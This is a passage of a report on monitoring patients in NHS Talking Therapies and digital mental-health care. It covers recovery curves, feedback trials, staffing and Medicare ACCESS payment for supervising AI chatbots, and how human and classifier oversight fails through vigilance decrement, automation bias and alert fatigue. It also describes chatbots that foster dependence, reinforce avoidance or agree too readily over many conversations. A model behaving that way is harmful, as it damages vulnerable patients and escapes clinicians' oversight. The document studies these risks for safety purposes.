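A patient has reliably improved if at least one of the two symptom scores has fallen by the reliable amount (6 points on the PHQ-9, 4 on the GAD-7) and neither has risen by that much. Reliable deterioration is the reverse. Suppose Leanne's PHQ-9 score fell from 13 to 7 while her GAD-7 score rose from 15 to 19. She would count as neither improved nor deteriorated. Her PWP needs to see both scores, because a dashboard that showed only those labels would hide the marked rise in her anxiety.

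Lower scores can mislead too. NHS England gives the example of a patient with post-traumatic stress disorder who has fewer intrusive memories because she is avoiding more reminders of the trauma. Similarly, Leanne might feel less anxious because she no longer answers the office phone. The WSAS, or a direct question about what she has been avoiding, is more likely to reveal this than the GAD-7.

### Expected recovery curves

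Reliable change compares a patient with their own first score, while an expected recovery curve compares them with earlier patients who started at the same level. *Trajectories of depression and anxiety symptom change during psychological therapy* describes the usual curve as rapid improvement between the second and fourth sessions, followed by a levelling off. It is therefore normal for a patient not to have changed by week two, but one who still hasn't by week six is well behind most others.

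Software draws a band around the average curve. In the system English services have tested, the band is meant to contain 80% of comparable patients' scores, so about one patient in ten should score above it in any one week. When a patient scores above the band, the chart shows a red signal and the patient is classed as "not on track".

Therapists need the comparison because they judge progress poorly without it, and they often overestimate how likely their own patients are to recover.

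### One patient under two rules

Tom, an invented patient with depression, uses an app at step 2 with support from a PWP. He starts with a PHQ-9 score of 16 and fills in the questionnaire in six of the next eight weeks, counting the first. His service is comparing two rules:

- **Fixed rule:** a clinician reviews him if his score rises by 6 points at any time, or if it has not fallen by 6 points by week 6.
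- **Curve rule:** a clinician reviews him as soon as a score is above the upper edge of the band.

The curve in this table is also invented:

| Week | Tom's score | Average for similar patients | Upper edge of band | Fixed rule | Curve rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 15 | 15 | 19 | No review | No review |
| 3 | 16 | 12 | 18 | No review | No review |
| 4 | Missing | 10 | 17 | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
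| 5 | 18 | 10 | 16 | No review | Review |
| 6 | Missing | 9 | 16 | Review due, but no score | Cannot tell |
| 7 | 17 | 9 | 15 | Review | Review |
| 8 | 16 | 9 | 15 | Review | Review |

The curve rule prompts a review in week 5. Tom's score has risen by only 2 points, which could easily be noise, but most similar patients have improved a good deal by then. The fixed rule should prompt a review in week 6, but software that needs a score to apply the rule would not prompt one until week 7. If Tom had stopped answering after week 5, that software would never have prompted a review.

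The service can fix this by treating a missing score as no improvement. In its statistics, NHS England similarly counts patients without a final score as not recovered. Carrying the last score forward instead would be a mistake, because Tom's 16 from week 3 would still fall inside the band in week 4, and the chart would show him as on track when nobody knew how he was. A missed week should prompt a reminder, and a second missed week within a month should prompt a call from the PWP. Tom would get that call in week 6 under either rule.

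The curve rule can also miss patients who are not improving enough. Another patient who starts at 16 might drift down to 13 by week 6. Plenty of earlier patients also improved slowly or not at all, so her score stays inside the band and the curve rule never flags her. Only the fixed rule would lead to a review, because she has improved by only 3 points and still scores above the clinical cut-off of 10. Conversely, a patient who starts at 22 or more cannot deteriorate by 6 points, because the scale stops at 27. Services should use both rules, since checking them weekly takes almost no extra work once the software has the scores.

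### Trials of feedback to therapists

The main English evidence comes from Delgadillo, de Jong and colleagues (2018), in *Feedback-informed treatment versus usual psychological treatment for depression and anxiety*. They randomised 77 therapists in eight NHS trusts, who treated 2,233 patients. All the therapists could see charts of their patients' scores. Those in the feedback group also saw expected curves and red signals, and had six and a half hours of training. When a signal appeared, they were to discuss it with the patient, look for what was hindering progress, take the case to supervision, and check on later charts whether the new plan was working.

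Feedback made no clear difference to patients as a whole. Among those who went off track, patients finished about one point lower on both the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7 with feedback than without it. More importantly, 6.5% of off-track patients reliably deteriorated with feedback, compared with 11.1% without it, or roughly one fewer for every 22 patients flagged. (The trial counted a GAD-7 change as reliable at 5 points, whereas NHS England now uses 4.) Off-track patients were also more likely to improve reliably with feedback, but that difference could have been due to chance.

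This is a modest benefit from one day's training and some software. The researchers had no record of how often therapists discussed the signals with patients or supervisors, and the therapists were volunteers who knew which group they were in. The system classed 1,288 patients, or 58%, as off track. With a one-in-ten chance of crossing the threshold each week, many patients will be flagged at least once during treatment, particularly when two questionnaires are used. A supervisor cannot prioritise more than half of a caseload, so a service may want to put patients with repeated signals, or with both scores above the band, first.

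Results elsewhere are similar. *Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out* (De Jong, Conijn and colleagues, 2021) pooled 58 studies with 21,699 patients and found an average benefit of 0.15 standard deviations, and 0.17 for off-track patients. Given the spread of scores in the English trial, 0.15 standard deviations is about one point on the PHQ-9. Patients whose therapists received feedback were also slightly less likely to drop out, whereas Delgadillo and colleagues found no difference in drop-out.

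In one earlier trial that de Jong and colleagues describe, only half the therapists actively used the feedback reports, and only their patients benefited. *The Use of Routine Outcome Monitoring in Clinical Supervision*, a 2026 review, adds that the benefit depends on therapists being able to interpret the scores and discuss them with a knowledgeable supervisor. An app that emails a red signal to a busy PWP provides only the easiest part of what the English trial tested.

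### Changing treatment before it fails

A Swedish trial went further by giving therapists instructions for responding to a warning. *Proof of Concept for an Adaptive Treatment Strategy to Prevent Failures* (2019) followed 251 people in a nine-week online CBT programme for insomnia. In week 4, an algorithm identified 102 people for whom treatment seemed likely to fail. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to adapted treatment and half to continue as before.

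The adaptation began with a phone call of about 30 minutes to find out what was hindering the patient. Therapists could then offer telephone support, printed materials or more reminders, but they could not change the content of the therapy. Patients with adapted treatment had about a third of the odds of treatment failure of those whose treatment continued unchanged. Symptoms fell by more than half in 24 of the 51 patients with adapted treatment and in 13 of the 51 without it. Adapting treatment took an extra 14 minutes of therapist time per patient in each remaining week.

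The trial was small and excluded people with depression, so Tom's service cannot assume it would get equally good results. Still, the trial suggests that a patient flagged in week 4 or 5 may not need to move up a step immediately. A call to Tom might reveal that he works nights and never sees the app's morning reminders, which the service could easily reschedule. *Randomized controlled trial on feedback-informed internet-delivered psychodynamic therapy for adolescents with depression* reports an attempt to test similar warnings in week 3, but the researchers could not recruit enough participants.

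### Machine-learning predictions

Newer tools are designed to predict treatment failure from more than questionnaire scores. Researchers in Stockholm trained a model on weekly scores, homework reports and messages with therapists from over 6,000 past patients of an online clinic. *Study protocol for a triple-blind randomised controlled trial* (Bjurner, Hentati Isacsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of the model with 401 patients who had depression, social anxiety or panic disorder. Therapists in one group see which patients are at risk and get guidance on adapting those patients' treatment.

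To address a weakness of the English trial, the researchers told the control therapists that they were testing a more intensive form of supervision, so that both groups would believe they had the new method. The protocol predates the analysis, so it cannot show whether the predictions help patients. Even a good result would not by itself prove that machine learning works better than a simple curve, because the control therapists have neither.

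Predictions made before treatment are much less useful for deciding when to step in. *Prediction of Clinically Meaningful Improvement After Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (2026) combined clinical, social and genetic data on 1,790 patients. Its best model would rank a patient who later improved above one who did not about 75% of the time. This is not accurate enough to decide anyone's treatment in advance, so a service still has to monitor patients' progress during treatment.

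All these studies concerned treatment with a human therapist. Generative chatbots need at least as much monitoring because their results vary so widely. In *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) pooled 14 randomised trials and found an average benefit of 0.30 standard deviations. But their prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new setting would probably fall, ran from −0.85 to 1.67. A service that buys a chatbot based on the average could find that its patients do worse with it than without it.

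### Patients who go quiet

Tom's missing weeks may mean that he feels better, is bored with the app or is too low to open it, and the app cannot distinguish between these. Most Limbic Care users in the NHS groups had also stopped working through the material by week six, so a service needs a routine for responding when patients stop using the app.

*Study protocol of a randomized controlled superiority trial* describes a good routine for monitoring patients in an online treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. Therapists log in every Monday, Wednesday and Friday to check each patient's progress, even if the patient has written nothing, and send everyone at least one substantial message a week. A psychological wellbeing practitioner with dozens of app users could not do all this, but could keep a list of anyone who has neither opened the app nor sent a score for ten days. A person should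 then contact them, since they will probably ignore another automatic reminder as they did the earlier ones.

The app should never close a case for inactivity, because that would discharge the patient without a clinician's decision and would most affect people who are doing badly.

### Heavy use and dependence

Frequent use can be as worrying as silence, though a supplier may report it as good engagement. Mahat-Shamir and colleagues list signs that a chatbot is not enough for someone, including growing distress despite repeated use and increasing reliance on it without any improvement in how the person functions.

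Clinicians cannot distinguish these patients from those who are practising a lot by counting messages alone. Suppose Leanne goes from 20 messages a week to 90. If she is doing more exercises and her WSAS score is falling, she may be improving. If she mostly asks whether her manager is angry with her, and she still avoids the phone, the app has probably become part of the problem, because it gives her reassurance whenever she wants it and she never learns that she can manage without it.

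No established number of messages marks dependence, so software should flag a sharp rise in messages when scores stay flat and leave the judgement to the PWP. The PWP could agree with her that the app will stop answering repeated requests for reassurance and will suggest the worry exercise instead. Cutting her off suddenly would be harsh and might drive her to an unsupervised general chatbot.

### Changes across many conversations

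A series of conversations with an AI can harm a patient even when each one looks acceptable, and a filter that checks one message at a time will miss that harm. In *Alignment Plausibility*, Williams, Zannone and Mateen (2026) therefore argue that oversight of AI in mental health should follow a patient's course over time, as clinical supervision does. They write that over weeks or months a model may weaken someone's sense of agency, displace human relationships, reinforce avoidance or amplify distorted beliefs.

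The proposal is part of a wider test for regulators to apply. A developer would have to show that it had specified clinical values for its system, trained the system to follow them and set up oversight to detect drift after release. Williams and colleagues say the oversight is perhaps the least developed of the three, and that systematic monitoring of psychological outcomes after release, beyond acute risks, "remains rare".

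The paper makes an argument and offers no new data on how often patients become dependent or drift in this way. Its comparison with supervision is also imperfect, because a supervisor can ask a PWP why they chose an approach and expect them to remember the answer next week. But the paper's central point is hard to dispute. Leanne's plan to ignore the phone could result from a dozen kind replies, none of which a reviewer would mark as faulty.

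Existing tools do parts of this work. Limbic's Unpacked tracks each patient's questionnaire scores through treatment, and its clinicians review progress. Grow Therapy's automated grader covers every conversation, but the company describes scores only for individual conversations, not for how a patient changes across them. Williams and colleagues single out SIM-VAIL, a test with simulated patients by Weilnhammer and colleagues, as promising. However, its conversations ran to ten exchanges at most, far shorter than the months-long periods that concern Williams and colleagues.

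In the meantime, a service could use a simpler monthly check in which the PWP compares the summary from Leanne's first week with the latest one. The PWP would look at what she avoids, whom she talks to besides the app, how often she asks for reassurance and which exercises she does unprompted. This takes perhaps five minutes, and the PWP can bring any change to supervision along with Leanne's scores.

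### Who changes the step

In NHS Talking Therapies, the clinician decides whether to change a patient's step together with a case management supervisor and the patient. NHS England expects scheduled reviews, informed by the patient's scores. After a review, the patient may move up a step if they have not improved, down if a less intensive treatment would now be enough, or out if they need something different or no treatment. Software can add a patient to the review agenda, but it should not change their step or tell them that it has changed.

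A patient who finishes low-intensity treatment and still scores above a clinical cut-off should have at least one full course of high-intensity therapy in the same episode of care. If she barely used the app, the service should ask why rather than have her repeat it, because low use may be a sign that she needs to work with a person.

Stepping patients down or discharging them calls for as much caution as stepping them up. NHS England warns services against discharging people as soon as their scores drop below the threshold, before they have learned enough to stay well. Tom might reach 9 on the PHQ-9 but still be unable to work, and his WSAS score would then be a reason to continue treatment. An app could suit him later for practising what he learned in therapy, provided he and his clinician have agreed when he should return.

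### When the app becomes a waiting room

*Clinically sufficient classification accuracy and key predictors of treatment failure* notes that stepped care may require people who need intensive treatment to fail at one or more lighter treatments first. Good tracking shortens the time they spend in treatments that aren't working, but only if a therapist is available to take them on.

If a service stepped up 40 patients a month but had room for only 30 to start high-intensity therapy, 120 people would be waiting after a year, and a new arrival would wait four months. Better software would identify these patients and add them to the queue sooner, but it would not shorten the queue.

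An app makes such a queue easy to overlook. Leanne would still open it, send her scores and receive her Wednesday message, so the dashboard would list her as an active patient. The national waiting standard would not show the delay either, because it measures the wait for a first session, which Leanne had long ago. It requires 75% of patients who have a course of treatment to have that session within six weeks of referral. NHS England considers it good practice to apply the same standard to each treatment a patient is offered, and says that patients should not wait much longer for step 3 than for step 2. Part of the programme's extra funding since 2024 is meant to reduce these hidden waits by raising the share of high-intensity therapists.

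The service should record the date on which the PWP and supervisor decided to step Leanne up, and count her as waiting from that day, however often she uses the app. She should know roughly how long the wait will be and whom to ring if she gets worse. She must also have a treating clinician until the new therapist has seen her. Otherwise the PWP may close the case before the therapist opens it, leaving nobody responsible for reading her weekly scores.

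## Staffing and paying for supervision

Leanne's PWP needs about five minutes to read her scores and the summary of her app use. In a service with 1,000 patients, doing this reading for everyone and handling the alerts, phone calls and meetings could occupy about eight full-time clinicians.

### Hours for 1,000 patients

Suppose each patient has three conversations a week with the app. That makes 3,000 conversations, as in the earlier classifier example, where the middle threshold produced 73 alerts a week. The other amounts in this table are also assumptions, which a service should replace with its own counts and timings:

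| Task | Assumption | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Reading alerts | 73 alerts, 10 minutes each | 12 |
| Responding to real danger | 14 patients, 45 minutes each for calls, notes and handover | 11 |
| Reading sampled conversations | 150 that an automated grader flagged and 150 random ones, 4 minutes each | 20 |
| Reviewing progress | Every patient once a fortnight, 5 minutes each | 42 |
| Planned patient contacts | Every patient once in four weeks, 20 minutes each with notes | 83 |
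| Meetings | 8 clinicians, 3 hours each, including their supervisors' time | 24 |
| Total | | 192 |

After holidays, sickness, training and administration, a full-time clinician might have an average of 25 hours a week left for these tasks. The service would then need 7.7 full-time clinicians, or one for every 130 patients.

Planned contacts affect the total most. Calling every patient fortnightly would add 83 hours a week, not counting the extra staff's own meetings. Weekly progress reviews would add 42 hours, and doubling the number of false alerts would add only ten. Reading alerts and sampled conversations, which is what most people mean by overseeing AI, takes 32 hours, or a sixth of the total. Most of the rest is ordinary care that patients would need whatever software they used.

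The table leaves out nights and weekends. Keeping one clinician on shift outside a 40-hour working week adds 128 paid hours a week, however few alerts arrive. One clinician might be enough at night for a service with 10,000 patients, so small services have good reason to share a rota.

### What ACCESS pays

If an hour of a clinician's work costs $60, including holidays and overheads, the supervision in the table costs about $600 per patient per year. Medicare's ACCESS programme, through which Limbic offers Unpacked, pays much less. *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets*, from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, sets a maximum of $180 for a patient's first year of care for depression or anxiety and $90 for a follow-on year. These terms run until the end of 2027.

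Medicare pays 80% of the $180, or $144. The patient owes the other $36, which the organisation may choose not to collect. Medicare pays $12 a month for the first six months, a total of $72, and withholds the other half of its share until the year is over.

To earn the rest in full, an organisation must get at least half of its patients to their targets. A patient who starts with 10 or more on the PHQ-9 must improve by 5 points, and one who starts with 10 or more on the GAD-7 must improve by 4. Anyone who starts below 10 on either questionnaire must finish below 10 on it. Patients must meet both targets, and those who drop out usually count as failures. Leanne started at 13 on the PHQ-9 and 15 on the GAD-7, so she would need to reach 8 and 11. Medicare would then count her as a success, but in England she would not count as recovered, because 11 is still above the GAD-7 cut-off.

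Some of these rules could work against good stepped care:

- Organisations have to report scores only at the start, quarterly and at the end. One that collected no others could take three months to notice that a patient such as Tom was not improving.
- They can submit final scores up to 180 days early, and a later relapse does not cancel the success.
- CMS can reduce payment if too many patients receive certain overlapping services from other Medicare providers. The list includes a psychiatric diagnostic evaluation, which is often how more intensive care begins, so referring a patient onward could cost the organisation money.

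### What $180 buys

If the organisation spends nothing on software, enrolment or reporting, $180 buys three hours of a clinician's time at $60 an hour, or about 3.5 minutes a week for a year. The $72 that Medicare pays before the final settlement buys about 1.4 minutes a week, and the $90 for a follow-on year buys about 1.7.

At $180 per patient, a service with 1,000 patients could pay for 58 hours of work a week. Reading alerts, responding to danger and sampling conversations would take 43 of those hours. The remaining 15 would leave less than a minute a week per patient for progress reviews, calls and everything else.

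Supervision is easier to afford if treatment is short. Twelve weeks at the level in the table takes about 2.3 hours and costs $138, which leaves $42 for software and occasional check-ins over the rest of the year. An organisation could afford proper supervision for patients who recover quickly, but it would lose money on those who need help for longer. Because it needs only half its patients to succeed, it also has little financial reason to spend ten hours on someone who is unlikely to reach the targets.

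The title of Becker's Behavioral Health's *'The economics just don't work'* quotes Anh Kremer, an executive at a Minnesota mental health provider, who welcomed the idea of ACCESS but was disappointed by its payment rates. Participants also give up ordinary Medicare billing for the patients they enrol, so they cannot charge separately for extra sessions. Even so, Vaidya (2026) reports in *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027* that the programme will expand to include substance use disorder next year.

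### Billing codes for clinicians

ACCESS also pays the patient's primary care or referring clinician. According to CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions*, the clinician can bill about $30 once every four months for reviewing an update from the organisation and recording an assessment and any action, such as a change of medication. Including a small payment for helping the patient get started, the total can reach about $100 a year. This review is a useful second look at the patient's progress, but the clinician does not see the conversations.

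Outside ACCESS, Medicare has three codes for digital mental health treatment, which Noridian's *Understanding Digital Mental Health Treatments*, a guide from a Medicare claims contractor, describes:

| Code | What it pays for |
|---|---|
| G0552 | Supplying the device and getting the patient started, once per course of treatment |
| G0553 | The first 20 minutes of treatment management in a month |
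| G0554 | Each further 20 minutes in that month |

A clinician who bills G0553 every month gives the patient four hours a year, an hour more than the whole $180 would buy. But to bill it, the clinician must prescribe an FDA-cleared device as part of a treatment plan. In 2026 CMS extended the codes to devices for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, again only alongside care that a clinician supervises (*Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule Summary*). The FDA had authorised no generative AI device for mental health by November 2025, and clinicians cannot use these codes for reading a patient's conversations with an unauthorised chatbot.

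Medicare is also raising its rates for collaborative care, in which a care manager and a consulting psychiatrist support a primary care team. Ruder's *CMS' final 2027 physician fee schedule* (2026) reports that the increase takes effect on 1 January 2027, while physician rates overall fall. Psychiatric News' *Collaborative Care Gets a Boost in New Fee Schedule* (2026) names poor payment as one reason few practices use the model despite good evidence for it. The payment is for a human team, but the care manager's work following patients between visits is already close to the progress reviews in the table.

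Payment for AI itself may also increase. *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a CMS plan from November that would pay for AI-enabled care by its results and allow the software more autonomy as evidence accumulates. Paying by results gives an organisation a reason to supervise well only if poor supervision affects the measured results. A missed suicidal message might not affect them, even if the patient died, because one death would barely change the share of patients who met their targets.

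### What human support adds

Research on internet-based CBT suggests which patients benefit most from a clinician's time. Karyotaki, Efthimiou and colleagues (2021), in *Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression*, combined individual patients' data from 39 trials. Immediately after treatment, patients with guidance from a person scored 0.8 points lower on the PHQ-9 than those who worked alone. The two groups did not clearly differ six and twelve months after the trials began. Of the patient characteristics the researchers examined, initial severity mattered most. Guidance added little for patients who started with a score of 5 to 9, but those who started at 10 or above generally did better with it.

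A service could use this finding to decide whom to call. If 400 of the 1,000 patients had mild symptoms and a clinician called them every eight weeks instead of every four, the service would save about 17 hours a week. It could spend those hours on patients with higher scores.

However, these trials mostly tested encouragement and feedback on fixed lessons. They do not show that a generative chatbot is safe for people with mild symptoms when nobody reads its conversations. Newer trials of AI tools do not settle this either. Feedback made no clear difference in the Swedish trial, and staff monitored every Therabot user.

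Human support also costs more than it saves, at least in the short term. FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) reports Caroline Pearson's evidence to the agency's advisory committee. Her organization, the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), evaluates digital health products. PHTI found that self-guided tools generally produced net savings, while blended care, which combines software with human support, increased total spending. Both helped people with mild to moderate symptoms who were receiving no other treatment.

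The psychiatrist John Torous objected that many of the underlying studies compared a tool with a waiting list. Pearson accepted the concern and offered to share results by type of comparison. A trial against a waiting list can show that a supervised app is better than nothing, but not how much the supervision contributed. Patricia Areán, who has led research on digital treatment, told the committee that people stay more engaged when a trial includes some human contact. Insurers also care about engagement, since very few people keep using most digital tools.

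### Where the saved time goes

NICE wants clinicians to spend the time saved at referral on patients' difficulties. The companies' figures measure how much shorter assessments became, so they do not show whether patients received that time later in treatment.

Payment rules often encourage services to use saved time differently. PHTI's *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026), a report on a workshop with health systems, insurers and technology companies, gives the example of high blood pressure, where a clinician paid per visit can use AI to see more patients for the same fee each. One clinician at the workshop complained that AI which only assists ends up "dropping more work on clinicians", because they have to review its recommendations between visits instead of seeing patients in visits they can bill. Under ACCESS, the organisation keeps whatever it does not spend, so it has a reason to return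 saved time to patients only when more contact would help enough of them reach their targets.

A service that promises to put the time it saves back into patient contact can show that it has done so by recording how many minutes each patient spends with a clinician before and after it introduces the tool. If assessments become 12 minutes shorter and total contact per patient also falls by 12 minutes, none of the saved time has gone back into each patient's contact. The service may have used the time to treat more people, which could be a good decision, but it should say so.

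### Training and who can do the work

Reviewers need to know the treatment well enough to notice when a friendly reply undermines it, as when the app helps Leanne avoid the phone. They also need to know that language models invent facts, agree too readily and can behave differently late in a long conversation. Most therapists in the survey by Blease and colleagues had no professional training in AI, so services will usually have to teach this themselves. New reviewers could score conversations that experienced colleagues have already scored, and start working alone once their scores are close enough to their colleagues'.

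PWPs can do much of the work in the table. They already carry out progress reviews and planned contacts, and they know the guided self-help that the app delivers, so they can also review sampled conversations about it. A PWP should be the only person on duty for suicidal messages only if they have further training in crisis work and a senior clinician to call. Someone more senior should approve new language models and judge conversations about trauma.

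American companies may face a stricter standard. Chase Chick of the app company Gray Sky AI told the FDA committee that the human in the loop should be a licensed clinician whenever AI gives any health-related support. England does not license PWPs in that sense, but they have specific training and close supervision, so job titles are a poor guide to whether someone can do this work.

Blood pressure care offers a precedent for dividing the work between licensed and unlicensed staff. PHTI describes a programme at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, in which unlicensed staff used algorithms to guide patients under pharmacists' supervision. The programme showed promise, but Mass General Brigham struggled to expand it, partly because no payment model would sustain it. Unlicensed staff can also do more in such a programme than in mental health care, because they work with numerical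 readings rather than having to interpret messages such as "I'm fine, just tired".

### A minimum staffing rule

Omer Liran asked the FDA committee how to stop companies from meeting a human-oversight rule with too few staff. American payment policy still has no good way to do this. CMS requires each ACCESS organisation to appoint a physician as clinical director, responsible for quality and compliance, and it can remove organisations that fail its standards on quality, safety or results. But its payment terms set no maximum caseload and require no particular type or intensity of patient contact beyond what is clinically appropriate.

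A fixed ratio, such as one clinician per 200 patients, would be easy to inspect. But it would treat an app that sends reminders the same as one that talks to patients every night. A better rule would start from the work:

required hours = sum of (number of items × minutes per item) ÷ 60

The company would calculate this every month from its logs and compare it with the hours on its rota. An inspector would check the company's figure for minutes per item, since it could make any rota look sufficient by claiming that a conversation takes 20 seconds to read.

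A company with 10,000 patients and the same workload per patient as in the table would need about 1,920 clinician hours a week. Twenty clinicians with 25 hours each would provide only 500. If the shortage were spread evenly, reviewers would have about one minute for each conversation that takes four minutes to review. The company could still truthfully say that clinicians supervise its tool. A regulator could require it to stop enrolling patients until its clinician hours matched its workload, and to report how many alerts and reviews were overdue.

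### Wider access with lighter supervision

Companies have a serious argument for supervising less. At $180 per patient, a program with 1,000 patients could buy 58 hours of supervision a week, enough to give only about 300 of them the full supervision in the table. The other 700 might get nothing. PHTI reports that participants in its workshop made a similar point about billing for oversight. They said that if a licensed clinician must stay involved, care runs into the same limits of time and access as before. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, told the FDA committee that unmet need was already driving people to generative AI and that well-designed products could help them at low risk.

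But reaching more users is a benefit only if the tool helps them, and the evidence for lightly supervised generative tools is still thin. Blood pressure is also an easier case than depression, because a cuff shows when treatment is failing, while a depressed patient who is getting worse may stop answering. Committee members also objected that underserved groups could end up with care from a bot while other people saw a human.

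The two sides disagree partly because they have different staff hours in mind. In the service with 1,000 patients, calling the 400 with mild symptoms half as often would free about 17 hours a week, probably without much harm to their recovery. Taking those 17 hours from alerts, responses and sampling instead would make it harder for the service to find out whether the tool was harming the people it had reached.

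## Why human review misses problems and how to test it

A service can pay for all those hours and still miss a dangerous conversation, because the clinician who reads it may not notice the problem. Most studies of such lapses have involved radar operators, airport screeners, radiologists and other doctors. Few experiments have involved mental health clinicians supervising AI, so the size of these effects in Leanne's service is uncertain.

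### Rare faults

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers missed more German submarines the longer they watched, although they were well trained and had good reason to concentrate. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of the research that followed, describes how Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory with a simulated radar display. His volunteers' accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session.

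*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that Mackworth also found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. A service should therefore schedule review in blocks of about 30 minutes, with other work in between, and tell reviewers what they missed.

Part of the decline seems to occur because people learn that signals are rarer than they expected, and so need stronger evidence before they report one. A reviewer who has just read 200 harmless conversations may notice an odd remark but not report it.

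People also miss more problems simply because problems are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, researchers slipped known cases into a practice's ordinary mammography work, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed more cancers there than in a test session where cancer was common.

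Reading a conversation takes more thought than watching a dial, which may help reviewers stay attentive. In some experiments with complex displays, performance hardly declined over several hours, though observers still missed many signals. Klein and Feltmate warn against applying laboratory results directly to real work.

### Accepting what the software wrote

Automation bias can lead a clinician to follow wrong advice or to fail to act because the software gave no prompt. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* applies this distinction to psychology, but its experimental evidence comes from medicine. In Leanne's service, a PWP might approve a bad exercise, or might not ask about suicide because the summary did not mention it.

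PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the closest experiment to reviewing a chatbot's messages, a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians edited AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the 18 drafts contained errors. On average the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor dealt with all four, yet 90% of the doctors considered the drafts trustworthy. More than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, so the doctors did not miss errors because they were rare. Clinicians who review messages before they are sent can therefore miss most of the errors.

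Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate its output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Doctors whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 14 percentage points lower than those given error-free recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read them was probably larger. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped.

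Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, which may have encouraged the radiologists to trust the rest. Reviewers could likewise come to trust a chatbot that performs well in its first month.

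Not every study finds that clinicians copy the software. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which doctors wrote much the same notes whether or not a chatbot had helped prepare the consultation. This is reassuring about routine use, but it does not show that the doctors would have noticed the chatbot's mistakes.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians deferred more to an AI suggestion when they saw it before forming their own view. This supports hiding the automated grader's score until a reviewer has given their own. Adding the AI's explanation is a less dependable remedy, since *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

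A warning about the particular case may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors in which half the AI recommendations were wrong. Some of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the judgements of three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations. A mental health service could try a similar rating on draft messages, but it would need to check whether a mistaken green rating makes reviewers less careful.

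### Frequent false alerts

In the service with 1,000 patients, about 60 of the 73 weekly alerts were false. A duty clinician who has closed a dozen false alarms since Monday may expect the next alert to be false too.

The best figures on this come from prescribing software and reminders in general medicine. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. Many of those decisions were right, because the alerts were irrelevant. *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) provides better evidence of fatigue. It found that primary care clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a visit.

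Mental health tools have little evidence behind them on this beyond opinion, such as Brooke Trainum's remark to the FDA committee that people often ignore frequent alerts. A service can collect its own evidence by having a second clinician reread 20 alerts a month that colleagues closed as false. If any of them was real, the service should check how quickly staff close alerts and how many they handle in a shift.

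### Fading skills

Clinicians may also get worse at tasks that software usually does for them. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so other changes between the two periods may explain some of the drop.

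There is no comparable measurement for therapists, and *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* treats loss of skill as a long-term risk rather than a direct result of using AI. It might happen because a PWP who always starts from a chatbot's report gets less practice at drawing out problems that a patient has not mentioned. A newly trained PWP may never learn to do this well. The service could have each PWP carry out one assessment in ten without seeing the report first, and a supervisor could observe some of these. The PWP would still read the report before ending the call, so that the patient loses nothing.

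### Assuming that someone else is watching

Leanne's PWP may assume that the clinical reviewer reads her messages, while the reviewer assumes that the PWP knows about her drinking. Both may assume that the classifier would have flagged anything serious.

Several checks protect patients well only if they work independently. Suppose the classifier misses 10% of dangerous conversations, the reviewer misses 30% and the PWP misses 50%. If all three examine every conversation independently, together they will miss 1.5% (0.10 × 0.30 × 0.50). If the reviewer and PWP open only the conversations the classifier flags, the three together will miss at least 10%, however many reviewers the service adds.

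There is little direct evidence on shared responsibility. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a laboratory study in which searching in pairs did not help people find more of the rare targets. In mental health, Scult and colleagues report that Grow Therapy's reviewers were less likely to find fault with a low-scoring conversation if the safety system had already intervened. The company says this is because the intervention had improved the conversation, but reviewers may also have relaxed because they could see that the system had acted. Hiding the intervention from a second group of reviewers would help separate the two explanations.

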